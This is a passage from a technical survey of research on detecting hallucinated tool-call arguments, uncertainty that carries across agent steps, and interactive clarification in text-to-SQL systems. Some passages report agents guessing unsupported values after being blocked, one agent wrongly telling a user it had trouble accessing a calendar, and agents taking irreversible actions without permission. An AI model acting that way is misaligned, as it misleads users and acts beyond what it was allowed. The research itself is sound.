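The results were much weaker on a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. The Critic's AUROC was 0.926 on the first test set but only 0.649 on ToolAlpaca. The judge fell to 0.630 and the linear probe to 0.514. The judge reads only text, so a change in the model's internal states can't fully explain the drop. The calls that this model wrote for unfamiliar tools may have been harder to assess. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh report that many detection errors occur when the original model breaks down, for example by repeating itself endlessly. A developer therefore can't assume that the 0.925 will carry over to another model.

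### When the gap becomes visible

Placing the trigger token at different points in the call also showed when the Critic could detect the problem. The Critic gave the verdict "ungrounded" an average probability of 20% before the call began, 16% after the tool name, and 95% once the model had written the name of the unsupported argument. For the flight, the signal would appear at `from=`, before the model had written a city, so an agent could in principle stop there and ask the user.

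The original model's internal states contain part of this signal, and the adapter makes it easier to read. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.616 on ToolAlpaca with the original states and 0.915 with the adapted ones. When the internal state at the trigger token of an ungrounded call was inserted into the processing of a grounded call, the verdict changed to "ungrounded" in 96% of cases, even though the text of the call was still fully supported.

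### Telling the agent which argument to fix

In the second half of the study, the Critic blocked suspicious calls before they ran. Some agents received only a message that the system had blocked a hallucination, while others also learned the name of the argument. The table shows results on 500 tasks from the same source as the training data. Precision is the share of executed argument values that were correct, and recall is the share of required values that the agent supplied correctly.

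| Feedback | Precision | Recall | Tasks completed | Good calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, nothing blocked | 49.7% | 54.8% | 16.4% | n/a |
| General message | 66.1% | 41.9% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| Named argument | 69.8% | 54.4% | 22.1% | 2.9% |

The general message stopped agents from using many bad values, but they also supplied fewer of the values they needed. Naming the argument kept the gain in precision and lost almost no recall. Both versions used the same detector, so the difference must come from what the agents did after a block. After the general message, 23.9% of agents recovered from the error, compared with 37.0% when the message named the argument.

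On 200 ToolAlpaca tasks, naming the argument raised the recovery rate from 20.0% to 29.3%, but the agents completed around 2% of the tasks in every version. Most of the failures had other causes, and only 27% of the failed attempts contained an ungrounded argument or a wrong tool.

Even when told which argument was unsupported, most blocked agents never recovered. Finding the unsupported argument is not enough if the agent doesn't then ask the user about it. One agent guessed the date, time and length of a meeting. When told that all three were unsupported, it asked the user for the day and time but guessed the length again. After a second block, it told the user it was having trouble accessing the calendar. Another agent guessed 6:00 for an alarm, was blocked, and tried 7:00.

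### Classifiers and judges

Other classifiers also use internal states, but they predict different things. The one by Yu and colleagues predicts whether each value is correct, so a lucky guess counts as a success. The one in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) averages the internal states of all the argument tokens and makes a single prediction for the whole call, so it can't identify which argument is wrong.

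In these tests, comparing three drafts was right on about 94% of calls, while the classifier was right on 73% to 86%, depending on the model. The difference in tasks may explain why this looks like the opposite of the Latent Critic result. The tasks here were mainly calculations, such as loan payments, for which the request normally contains the numbers, so the errors were probably mostly cases of model uncertainty, which drafts can reveal. Even so, comparing drafts caught fewer than half of Qwen-7B's errors.

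A general-purpose model can also check each argument without special training. For *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the conversation, the call and the schema, and asked it to list any values that the conversation didn't support. It accepted between 36.3% and 72.4% of the values written by 11 models, depending on the model; most of the models were from 2024. It accepted 83.1% of the values in the human-written reference calls. Some of the rejected reference values may have been unsupported, but many were probably rejected because the rule strictly required explicit mention. An agent that asked the user about every rejected value would ask about one in six arguments that a careful person had filled in.

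### Schema checks

A schema check takes almost no compute and needs no model. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a check that rejects a call if the tool doesn't exist, the call includes an argument the schema doesn't declare, a required argument is missing, or a value has the wrong type. It would reject a `book_flight` call with a made-up `override` argument, but it wouldn't reject `from="Melbourne"`, even if the user never gave a departure city.

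Schema checks are still useful. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to cause errors. When the models wrote calls as free text, they made errors in 13% to 57% of cases, including 34 calls to tools that did not exist. When the provider's software enforced the schema, only 3 calls were to nonexistent tools. In a separate test, however, 61 of 400 scripted calls that used the wrong tool's arguments satisfied the schema. Iyer points out that no schema check can reject such a call, because only the user's intention distinguishes it from a valid one.

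### Asking for two separate scores

A hard but clear task and an easy but incomplete one can get the same confidence score. Matsnev tried to separate the two kinds of doubt with a prompt alone. At each step, the agent reports its confidence in the action and, separately, how incomplete the request is. An incompleteness score of 0 means the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the agent would have to guess at a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

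Matsnev measured success with *F1*, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent asked. Average F1 across five models rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks, compared with the prompt that asked for a single score.

Half of the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of about 0.67. The two-score prompt barely beats that on the household tasks and falls well short of it on the shopping tasks. When the agent asked, the request was actually incomplete in only 45% of the shopping tasks, compared with 71% of the household tasks, averaged across the models. The prompt also produces one score for the entire request, which can't show which detail is missing. The agent's written explanation may mention what is missing, but the study did not test whether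 it names the right detail.

The extra scores may also distract the agent from its task. Across all models and environments, the average success rate fell slightly, from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, but GPT-5.1's rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of realistic website tasks. Matsnev expects training to work better than prompting, as it did for SAGE-Agent, a system that also chooses which question to ask.

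### Values taken from the wrong place

The simplest test for an ungrounded argument is to search the conversation for its value. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tried this and got an AUROC of 0.670 on their first test set and 0.731 on ToolAlpaca. The ToolAlpaca score is higher than the linear probe's, and the search needs no training.

Checking whether a value appears in the conversation often fails because the value can appear there for another reason. If the user mentions a sister in Melbourne, a model may use Melbourne as the departure point. On the first test set, 73% of the grounded values appeared in the conversation, but so did 51% of the ungrounded ones. This also casts doubt on the training labels, because the third labelling step removes the flag from any value that appears in the user's messages. The Critic probably learned from some misplaced values labelled "ok".

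*System 1 agents* (2026) counts these errors separately. It tested four small agents on about 1,800 calls each, including some for requests that lacked a required value. None of the agents filled these gaps with a value that had no source, but each filled them two to six times with a value written elsewhere.

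## Arguments that come from earlier steps

An agent can take a value from the right place and still be wrong, because an earlier step put the wrong value there. Suppose Ana Silva already has a flight to Sydney and asks the agent to move it to Saturday. The agent needs her booking number, so it makes two calls:

```
find_booking(surname="Silva", to="Sydney")
change_booking(booking="K7Q2MX", date="2027-03-27")
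```

Two passengers named Silva are flying to Sydney, and the search returns `K7Q2MX`, the booking reference for the wrong one. The agent copies the reference exactly and changes the wrong passenger's flight.

Checks on the second call will probably miss this, because the doubtful choice was to search by surname alone, one call earlier. The model gives the copied number a probability close to 1, and ten drafts of the call would all contain it. The number also fits the schema and is grounded in the search result.

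### Doubt that an earlier call passes on

*Inherited doubt* is doubt about a value that exists because an earlier step may have gone wrong. Any other doubt arises in the current call and would remain even if every earlier step were settled. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the two with a formula, which for two calls is

H(Y₂ | x) = H(Y₂ | Y₁, x) + I(Y₂; Y₁ | x)

Here x is the request, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two calls. The left side is the entropy of the second call across all possible first calls. The right side splits it into H(Y₂ | Y₁, x), the doubt that arises in the second call, and I(Y₂; Y₁ | x), the inherited doubt. Suppose the model searches by email address with probability 0.7, which finds Ana's booking, and by surname with probability 0.3, which finds the stranger's. It then copies whichever number it gets. The second call adds no doubt, so all 0.61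 of the entropy is inherited.

Redrafting only the second call would give an entropy of 0. Duan and colleagues therefore have the model draft several decisions at every step and continue from one chosen at random. They estimate the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps by how much the drafts at those steps differed. On operating-system tasks and questions that require several searches, their method improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single answers.

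However, if the model always searches by surname, the drafts of the first call agree, so the method passes no uncertainty on to the second call. The method also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what the tools return, so it has no term for a search that finds the wrong record.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that a tool's result has no token probabilities, and that a confident mistake can produce a misleading result that makes the next step look more certain. Mao proposes carrying confidence from step to step and reducing it when a result is surprising. The method compares the expected and actual results by broad category, such as success, error or empty. This could catch a failed search, but not one that finds the wrong Silva, because that counts as a success. The proposal has not yet been tested on agents.

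### Why step scores don't simply multiply

Suppose the search finds the right booking 70% of the time and the agent always copies the number it gets into the second call. Each call contains the right information 70% of the time, and the whole run also succeeds 70% of the time, because the second call is wrong only when the first is. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.49, which is too low. The correct product uses the chance that each step is right *given that the earlier ones were*, which here is 0.7 × 1.

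Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying perfectly calibrated step scores can produce a badly calibrated result. In real runs, they also had the agent state at each step its confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. Their baseline was a simple model that used only the step number. The tasks were HotpotQA, where the agent looks up facts to answer a question in at most six steps, and ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps.

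| Task and model | Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated chance of success | 0.591 | 0.125 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.630 | 0.084 |
| | Step number only | 0.562 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated chance of success | 0.533 | 0.209 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.193 |
| | Step number only | 0.755 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated chance of success | 0.293 | 0.650 |
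| | Product of step confidences | 0.662 | 0.093 |
| | Step number only | 0.768 | 0.009 |

In the household tasks, the step count predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence did, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. The step-number model had an advantage in the calibration comparison because it learned from the outcomes of other runs and the agents did not. Rescaling the stated confidence removed nearly all of its calibration error but did not make it good at ranking runs by their risk of failure.

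The agents were most overconfident late in a run. Over the last ten steps in the household, Qwen's stated chance of success was too high by an average of 42 percentage points, and Llama's by 83. A newer commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was overconfident at every step on HotpotQA. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was about twice as large.

### Scoring the finished run

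In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) gave each finished run a single score. They tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3, on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley function-calling benchmark and on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Some scores required three more runs of the same task.

| What the score uses | Extra runs | AUROC, best version |
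|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's judgment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to another model | 3 | 0.686 |

These averages are higher than can be expected in practice, because they use whichever version of each score did best for each model and task. A developer would have to choose a version in advance, and that choice matters a great deal for token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, one score based on the least confident action had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks but 0.24 on the telecom tasks. Across all the token-probability scores, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5.

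Asking a model to judge its own run takes only one more call, but the results were uneven. When the model was asked whether it had succeeded, the probability it gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the Berkeley tasks and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Calibration error for the two kinds of self-judgment ranged from 0.05 to 0.56. There were only 50 airline tasks, so small differences between scores on them mean little.

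Agreement on actions did best on average, but it compares only the types of action, not their arguments. Two runs that change different passengers' bookings would therefore count as agreeing perfectly. Comparing outcomes could reveal the difference if at least one of the extra runs searches another way. Bouchard and Chauhan also kept the history of some airline runs fixed and regenerated only the next action. The AUROC was at most 0.588, which suggests that much of the useful uncertainty lies in how the earlier steps might have gone.

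### Finding the step where the error began

None of the scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested can identify the faulty step, and their study had no step labels for checking such a score. Lin and colleagues could locate first errors in the household simulator because it includes an expert planner, which shows whether each action moves the agent further from its goal. The first error came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. Average stated confidence in that action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so low confidence would rarely have identified the error.

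Agents often recovered from an error but still failed the task, because undoing the error used up steps they needed. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent got back to a point where the remaining plan was no longer than before the error, but no more than 10% of all runs with an error succeeded.

Researchers also try to find the faulty step after a run has failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method picks exactly that step.

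Later steps often look worse than the one that caused the trouble. A plausible but wrong argument can lead to a series of error messages and retries, and a method that scores each step separately may blame the last retry. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method has two stages:

1. It scores each step by how far a language model's internal representation of it departs from patterns that are common in other runs.
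2. It adds part of each later step's score to the earlier steps that the later one relied on, using the model's attention weights to estimate how much it relied on each.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method found the right step in 47.6% of short failed runs, which averaged about nine steps, and 34.5% of longer ones, which averaged 52. Without the second stage, accuracy was 39.2% on the short runs and 33.3% on the long ones, so the second stage helped much less on long runs. Choosing the step with the least predictable text was right in only 3.7% of the short runs, worse than picking a step at random.

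*FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps and had similar results on the same benchmark, at 46.0% and 29.1%. Such methods are useful for debugging, but an agent about to change Ana's booking doesn't yet know whether the run will fail. Even in a failed run, these methods would usually identify the wrong step.

### Looking up the answer

The agent can settle some doubts without locating a past error or asking the user. For example, it could open booking `K7Q2MX` and compare the passenger's email address with the one on Ana's account. This check would change nothing in the airline's system and would expose the mistake before the agent moves the flight. Repeating the surname search would not help, because it would probably return the same booking.

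Databases allow similar checks. An agent that is unsure whether a table stores "Los Angeles" or "LAX" can list the values in the column. The same check could have corrected the faulty reference query that searched for `'timmothy'`, since the list of names would have shown `'Timmothy'`.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps in simulated shop and airline tasks. They found that 89.1% of the steps concerned information held in the outside world, such as account records and company rules, and 10.9% concerned information that had to come from the user. These proportions partly reflect customer service, where the company's systems hold most of the relevant facts. They still suggest that an agent that responds to doubt only by asking the user will often ask the wrong source.

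Their system decides between the sources by generating several interpretations of what the user might mean and estimating the probabilities of the possible next actions under each one. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the user. If they lead to the same probabilities but the choice of action remains uncertain, it uses read-only tools.

Suppose Ana asks for a "later" flight. If "later that day" clearly calls for one action and "later that week" for another, the disagreement between interpretations is log 2, or 0.69, and there is no doubt within either one, so the agent should ask Ana which she meant. If both interpretations leave the same two booking numbers equally likely, the disagreement is 0 and the doubt within each interpretation is 0.69, so the agent should look up the booking. The system checks for disagreement first because what it needs to look up may depend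 on what the user meant.

With this approach, an 8-billion-parameter agent completed 28.2% of the tasks, 4.6 percentage points more than with the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps per task. The approach would miss the original booking error if the model confidently copied `K7Q2MX` under every interpretation, because both measures would be 0. A cautious developer could require a lookup before any booking change, however confident the model is.

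### When agents look up, ask or guess

A record of a run normally shows only what happened after the option the agent chose. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available option from the same point. The options were to ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. After that one turn, the agent continued as usual.

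Whichever option came first, between 3.4% and 4.8% of the runs included an irreversible action without the required permission, so one question or lookup didn't make the rest of the run safe. A small model trained on these outcomes to choose among the options raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's overall score by up to 0.058. Each option was tried only once per decision point, so some of the training examples probably reflect luck.

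Agents often guess even when they could ask the user a question. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from a first-person camera. Its reviewers examined 78 successful runs by four models on tasks with an unclear request. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two interpretations still called for different choices. In three runs the user had given a clarifying answer, in three the agent had observed enough evidence to choose, and the other three were unclear. A success rate would count all 78 as good decisions, although most were lucky guesses.

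Looking things up can also make agents overconfident. Bouchard and Chauhan cite a 2026 study by Xuan and colleagues, which found that tools that supply evidence have this effect, while tools that verify an answer can reduce it. For Ana's booking, a second search by surname would supply more evidence of the same kind, but comparing email addresses would test the answer.

### What a lookup cannot settle

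A lookup can't reveal a preference that the user has never recorded. In an airline example from Li and colleagues, one agent retrieved the reservation and the available flights but never asked what the user meant by "later", and it booked the wrong flight. Another agent asked about the preference but also asked for a ticket number that it could have looked up, and the task stalled.

The missing departure city in the earlier flight request falls between these cases. The agent could read the user's calendar and find a meeting in Brisbane on Thursday evening. Brisbane then becomes more likely, but the user might go home to Melbourne before flying to Sydney. If no record shows where the user will be on Friday morning, the agent has to ask.

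## Turning a doubtful part into a question a user can answer

Asking where the user will be on Friday morning is easy, because `from` corresponds to an everyday question. A doubtful column in a database query is harder to ask about, especially if the user doesn't know SQL. Research on this problem, under the name *interactive semantic parsing*, predates language model agents. The software detects a doubtful part of the program, describes it in ordinary words and uses the user's answer to rebuild the program.

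### The loop on one query

Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, designed a general version of this loop, called MISP. It works with an existing text-to-SQL system that writes a query one component at a time. Suppose the user wants the numbers of all flights from Los Angeles, and the probabilities below are invented:

1. **State.** The state is the query so far, with a probability for each component. The system has written `SELECT flno` with a probability of 0.97. It now picks `destination` as the column for the `WHERE` clause, with a probability of 0.55.
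2. **Error detector.** The detector compares the latest component's probability with a threshold, such as 0.8. The column `flno` passed, but `destination` does not.
3. **Question generator.** A template turns the doubtful component into a yes-or-no question: "Does the system need to consider any conditions about 'destination'?"
4. **User.** The user answers no.
5. **World model.** This component updates the state. It rules out `destination`, and the text-to-SQL system moves to its next most likely column, `origin`.

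If the system is also unsure about `origin`, it asks again. It tries up to three alternatives, and if the user rejects them all, it keeps its original choice. It then writes the operator and the value, checking each in the same way, and runs the finished query.

The user answers before the system writes the operator and the value, so those later parts can reflect the correction. However, the detector checks only the latest component, so it can't return to an earlier one that begins to look wrong as the system writes more of the query.

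Yao and colleagues tested MISP with a simulated user, a program that answers each question by checking the reference query. WikiSQL is a dataset of fairly simple questions, each about a single Wikipedia table. The results table shows the share of queries that matched the reference query.

| System and dataset | Alone | With MISP | Questions per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet, WikiSQL | 61.5% | 78.2% | 1.7 |
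| SQLova, WikiSQL | 79.7% | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| SyntaxSQLNet, Spider | 19.0% | 31.5% | 3.8 |

The paper summarizes the improvement as 10 to 15 percentage points. These three systems are far weaker than current models, so the size of the gain is mainly of historical interest.

The error detector may not work with newer systems either. With SQLNet and a threshold of 0.5, only 17% of MISP's questions were about components that were already right, compared with 32% for the alternative detector, which measured how much a probability varied when random parts of the network were switched off. But in Hasson and Guo's tests, a newer model's log-probabilities were no better than guessing at finding wrong SQL nodes. The older systems predicted whole components, such as a column, which may have made their probabilities more informative. A modern version of MISP would probably need one of the other detectors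 described earlier.

### Asking after the query is finished

A year before MISP, *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues) took a finished query from any text-to-SQL system and looked for errors in it. In the paper's example, the user asks which countries joined NATO before 2004, but the initial query counts the countries instead of listing them and looks for a joining date equal to 2004.

DialSQL's first question is whether the user wants the total number of results. When the user says no, DialSQL offers the average or all the results, and the user chooses all the results. The next question is whether the date of joining is 2004. The user says no again and chooses "date of join is before 2004" over an option about the date of invitation.

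DialSQL uses a separate neural network to predict the type of error, its location and possible replacements. Because it doesn't need the text-to-SQL system's probabilities, it would be useful with closed models. Gur and colleagues had no real conversations to train on, so they randomly altered correct queries and generated dialogues that corrected the errors.

With SQLNet on WikiSQL, DialSQL raised accuracy from 61.3% to 69.0% and asked an average of 2.4 questions. MISP later reached 72.9% with the same system while asking an average of 1.1. DialSQL was limited partly by the options it offered. It showed up to five, and showing ten made no notable difference, but accuracy rose to 83.7% when the simulated user could supply the right replacement instead of choosing from a list.

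PIIA, described in *What Do You Mean by That?* (2020), looks for the problem in the user's question rather than in the generated SQL. It finds unclear words, asks the user a multiple-choice question about them, then rewrites the original question and sends it back to the text-to-SQL system. In the flight example, it might ask whether Los Angeles is the origin or the destination, then change the request to "flights whose origin is Los Angeles".

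This approach also works with any text-to-SQL system, but it makes the system rewrite the whole query, which could change parts that were already right. PIIA also interrupts very often. In their 2023 study of error detection, Chen and colleagues report that it interrupted the user on 98% of the questions in Spider's development set, although the underlying system got 49% right without help. Nearly half of its interruptions therefore concerned correct queries.

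### Four ways to ask about the same column

A doubt about `destination` can reach the user in several forms:

| Form | What the user might see or write |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Should the query have a condition on the destination?" |
| Choice | "Is Los Angeles the origin or the destination?" |
| Free text | The user writes, "I meant flights that leave from Los Angeles." |
| Editable explanation | The user changes "destination" to "origin" in a description of the query. |

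A yes-or-no question is easy to answer, but a "no" may rule out only one of several possibilities. Suppose the departure city in the flight call is Melbourne with probability 0.6, Brisbane with 0.3 and Perth with 0.1. An agent that asks about Melbourne first and then, if necessary, about Brisbane needs 1.4 questions on average. It could get the answer in one question by listing all three cities or by asking, "Which city are you leaving from?"

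An open question also helps when the right answer is missing from the agent's list, but the agent must then interpret whatever the user writes.

### Corrections in the user's own words

Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) studied free-text corrections in *Speak to your Parser*. They collected wrong queries from a text-to-SQL system and used templates to explain each one in ordinary language. Ten annotators read the explanations and wrote corrections of at most 15 tokens. For example, when a query returned addresses instead of names, one annotator wrote, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". The resulting dataset, SPLASH, has 9,314 pairs of questions and corrections, including paraphrases by other annotators.

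Most of the errors were small enough for short corrections to be practical. More than 78% of the wrong queries were within three edits of the reference. About 68% of the edits changed a single token, and most of those tokens were table or column names.

However, the systems of the time could rarely apply the corrections. The best one fixed 25% of the wrong queries, which raised accuracy on Spider from 41.3% to 53.7%. When the corrections were shuffled among the questions, it fixed only 5.6%, so it did use what the annotators wrote. Replacing each wrong query with the text-to-SQL system's second choice would have fixed 12%.

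Elgohary and colleagues sampled 200 corrections and found that 81.5% fully described the necessary change, 13.5% described only part of it, and 5% just restated the original question. They use the first figure to estimate the share of queries humans would fix, but they didn't ask anyone to repair the queries. Incomplete corrections were more common when the query contained large errors. Current language models are probably much better at applying a clear correction, but even a perfect model may have to ask again when the correction covers only one of several mistakes.

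### Editing an explanation

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, let users edit the explanation itself. Their system, STEPS, splits a query into clauses and describes them in the order in which the database runs them. The wrong flight query would become something like this:

1. From the flight table,
2. keep the records where the destination is Los Angeles.
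3. Return the flight number.

The user replaces "destination" with "origin" in step 2. STEPS compares the old and new descriptions to find the clause that needs changing. For simple edits, such as a different column name, it changes the SQL directly. For anything more complicated, a trained model translates the edited step into a new clause. This model translated 90.6% of clauses correctly in a separate test.

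With a simulated user, STEPS raised accuracy on Spider from 57.6% to 97.9%, while MISP reached 64.4% with the same text-to-SQL system. But the simulated user found every error and described the right clause by automatically paraphrasing an explanation of the reference query. The result shows that STEPS can apply a nearly perfect correction, but a real user would first have to find the error and describe the change, which are the hard parts.

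Tian and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 24 people, 20 of whom were beginners in SQL or had never used it. Each person had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks, half of them classed as hard or extra hard. Participants could not edit the SQL directly. DIY, the third tool, lets users replace parts of a query from drop-down menus.

| Tool | Form of feedback | Tasks completed | Completed correctly |
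|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | Yes or no | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| DIY | Drop-down menus | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| STEPS | Editable explanation | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Participants completed more than three times as many tasks correctly with STEPS as with MISP. Beginners, novices and experts performed similarly, although there were only four experts. Half the participants found MISP's way of asking for feedback inefficient, and 11 felt limited by DIY's menus.

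These results suggest that people need to see what a query does as well as answer questions about it, but they don't show that an editable explanation is best for every structured action. If a call is missing only the departure city, a single question is enough, and a full explanation would just give the user more to read. For a long query, an agent could show the explanation and highlight the step it rates most likely to be wrong. STEPS doesn't estimate which step is wrong, so the user has to check them all.

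### A better trigger

An interactive system also has to decide when to interrupt the user. Chen and colleagues tested whether their error detector, which reads the user's question and the finished query, was a better basis for this decision than the text-to-SQL system's own uncertainty. They assumed the user would fix every wrong query the detector flagged. The table shows how many interactions three text-to-SQL systems needed to reach 95% accuracy on roughly 1,000 Spider questions.

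| Trigger | SmBoP | RESDSQL | NatSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 535 | 482 | 573 |
| Variation with parts of the network switched off | 412 | 465 | 597 |
| Trained error detector | 356 | 382 | 384 |

The detector needed 14% to 33% fewer interactions than the better of the two older triggers. (The paper gives the range as 16% to 33%.)

The reduction in unnecessary interruptions is larger. NatSQL started at about 71% accuracy, so reaching 95% required fixing about 240 queries. With the low-probability trigger, about 330 of the 573 interactions therefore concerned queries that were already right. The trained detector reduced that number to about 140.

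Users won't fix every error, so a real system would need more interactions or might never reach 95%. An agent can use the detector to decide when to ask, but the detector scores only the whole query, so the agent needs another method to decide which part to ask about.

### Requests with several gaps

In the tests so far, the system usually starts with a reasonably complete question and makes a mistake in translating it. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, tested models on requests that leave out information the model needs. The full benchmark has 600 tasks, and each contains an average of 3.9 ambiguities of several kinds:

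- The user's words are vague, as in "elderly people".
- The goal is clear but a detail is missing, such as the number of decimal places.
- The documentation lacks a definition. In one example, "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, but the entry that explains AVS has been removed.
- The database itself is unclear, for example because an important field has empty values.

A task with several gaps is much harder than a task with one. If a model had a 70% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, it would resolve every gap in only about a quarter of tasks with four gaps.

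The benchmark has two modes. In the conversational mode, the model can question a simulated user before it writes the query. It can ask at most three more questions than there are annotated ambiguities, and it gets one chance to revise a failed query. In the agentic mode, the model decides when to ask the user, inspect the database, read the documentation or submit a query. Each action uses part of a fixed budget.

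Every task also has a follow-up request, which the model receives only if it completes the first request. The table shows results for five of the seven models.

| Model | Conversational, first request | Conversational, both | Agentic, first request | Agentic, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
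| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.0% | 8.3% | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |

All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The differences between the two modes may last longer than the scores. GPT-5 ranked highest in the agentic mode but lowest on the first request in the conversational mode.

Huo and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 did poorly in the conversational mode because of the questions it asked. To test this, they gave it the clarification exchanges that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had had with the simulated user, then asked it to write the final query. Its success rate rose significantly with either model's exchanges. GPT-5 could evidently write more of the queries once it had the right information, so its own questions were part of the problem.

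In the agentic mode, models tended to rely on the two most resource-intensive actions, asking the user and submitting a query, which together made up 61% of their actions. They made less use of the documentation and the database's structure. As with Ana's booking, they could probably have found some of the answers they needed without asking anyone.

A fair benchmark for clarification would also show how well each model does when no information is missing. Huo and colleagues made this comparison on a smaller set of tasks by giving models all the necessary information at the start. The BIRD-INTERACT project website, *Re-imagining Text-to-SQL Evaluation via Lens of Dynamic Interactions* (2025), reports that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could match or beat this score through conversation, given enough turns. The other models scored lower when they had to ask for information, even with extra chances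 to do so.

### Simulated users know too much

Simulated users make large tests practical, but they can give away the answer. Huo and colleagues found that ordinary simulators, which are language models that can see the reference query, mishandled up to 67% of the questions they should have refused to answer. For example, the agent being tested could ask for the solution and receive part of it.

The paper's own simulator first classifies the question as about a known ambiguity, about another part of the query, or inappropriate. It then answers using only the relevant piece of the reference query, which it finds in the syntax tree if necessary. This cut the failure rate to as little as 2.7%. On 100 tasks, the seven models' success rates with this simulator had a correlation of 0.84 with their success rates with human experts, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulator. The new simulator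 is therefore better for comparing models, but a correlation doesn't show that models succeed as often with real people as with the simulator.

Even a user simulator that works as intended always has the answer, because each ambiguity that the annotators added to BIRD-INTERACT has a single correct clarification. An ambiguity in a real request may not have one. A user who asks about "elderly people" may never have thought about whether that means over 65 or over 70.

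The older studies show how much this can matter. In each row below, three people worked through 100 questions, and the figures are the share of final queries that matched the reference.

| System | No questions | Simulated user | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialSQL with SQLNet | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| MISP with SQLNet | 58% | 77% | 63% |
| MISP with SQLova | 83% | 92% | 84% |
| MISP with SyntaxSQLNet | 18% | 29% | 23% |

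In every case, real people produced less than half the gain that the simulated user did, and almost no gain with SQLova, the strongest system.

Yao and colleagues traced most of the difference to participants not knowing what the questions meant, since they had not written them. One question referred to "the city for kanjiža", and few people would know that the table lists Kanjiža as an "Urban Settlement". In 80% of the cases where participants' choices differed from the simulator's, the original question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong.

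When Yao and colleagues let participants see the table's contents and the reference query, accuracy with SQLova rose to 91%, close to the simulated result. The reference query gave away much of the answer, so this figure probably overestimates accuracy in ordinary use. The original 84% is probably an underestimate, because people who ask their own questions usually have a better idea of what they want.

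### Questions that users can't understand

Users may also know what they want but not understand the question. MISP's templates insert the column name as it appears in the database. This works for `destination`, but a user who wants a list of schools is unlikely to know whether the query needs a condition on `rtype`, the column that separates schools from school districts. The system could get the same information by asking, "Do you want schools only, or school districts too?"

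Good explanations help people a lot, and a user's approval is useful evidence that a query is right, but it isn't proof. In the SPLASH study, annotators who knew no SQL saw explanations of 427 correct queries mixed in with wrong ones, and they recognized 96.4% of the correct ones. The STEPS participants had more trouble. About one in seven of the timed tasks they completed was wrong, even though they had read the explanation and could have changed it.

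Poorly chosen questions can also introduce errors. DialSQL's human participants chose "None of the above" 15% of the time, often because the system offered replacements for a condition that was already correct. An agent should always offer this option, because without it a user may have to replace a correct part with a wrong one.

### When one answer affects other parts

Correcting one part can leave the rest of the action invalid. In a condition such as `origin = "Los Angeles"`, the operator and value make sense only with the right column. When MISP asked users about low-probability components on Spider, about 60% of its questions were about wrong components that it couldn't fix. Sometimes the right option was too far down the system's list, and sometimes an earlier component was already wrong, so the user could keep answering correctly without getting a correct query.

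STEPS uses three rules to fit an edited clause into the rest of the query:

- If the clause mentions a table that the query doesn't use, STEPS joins that table to the existing one.
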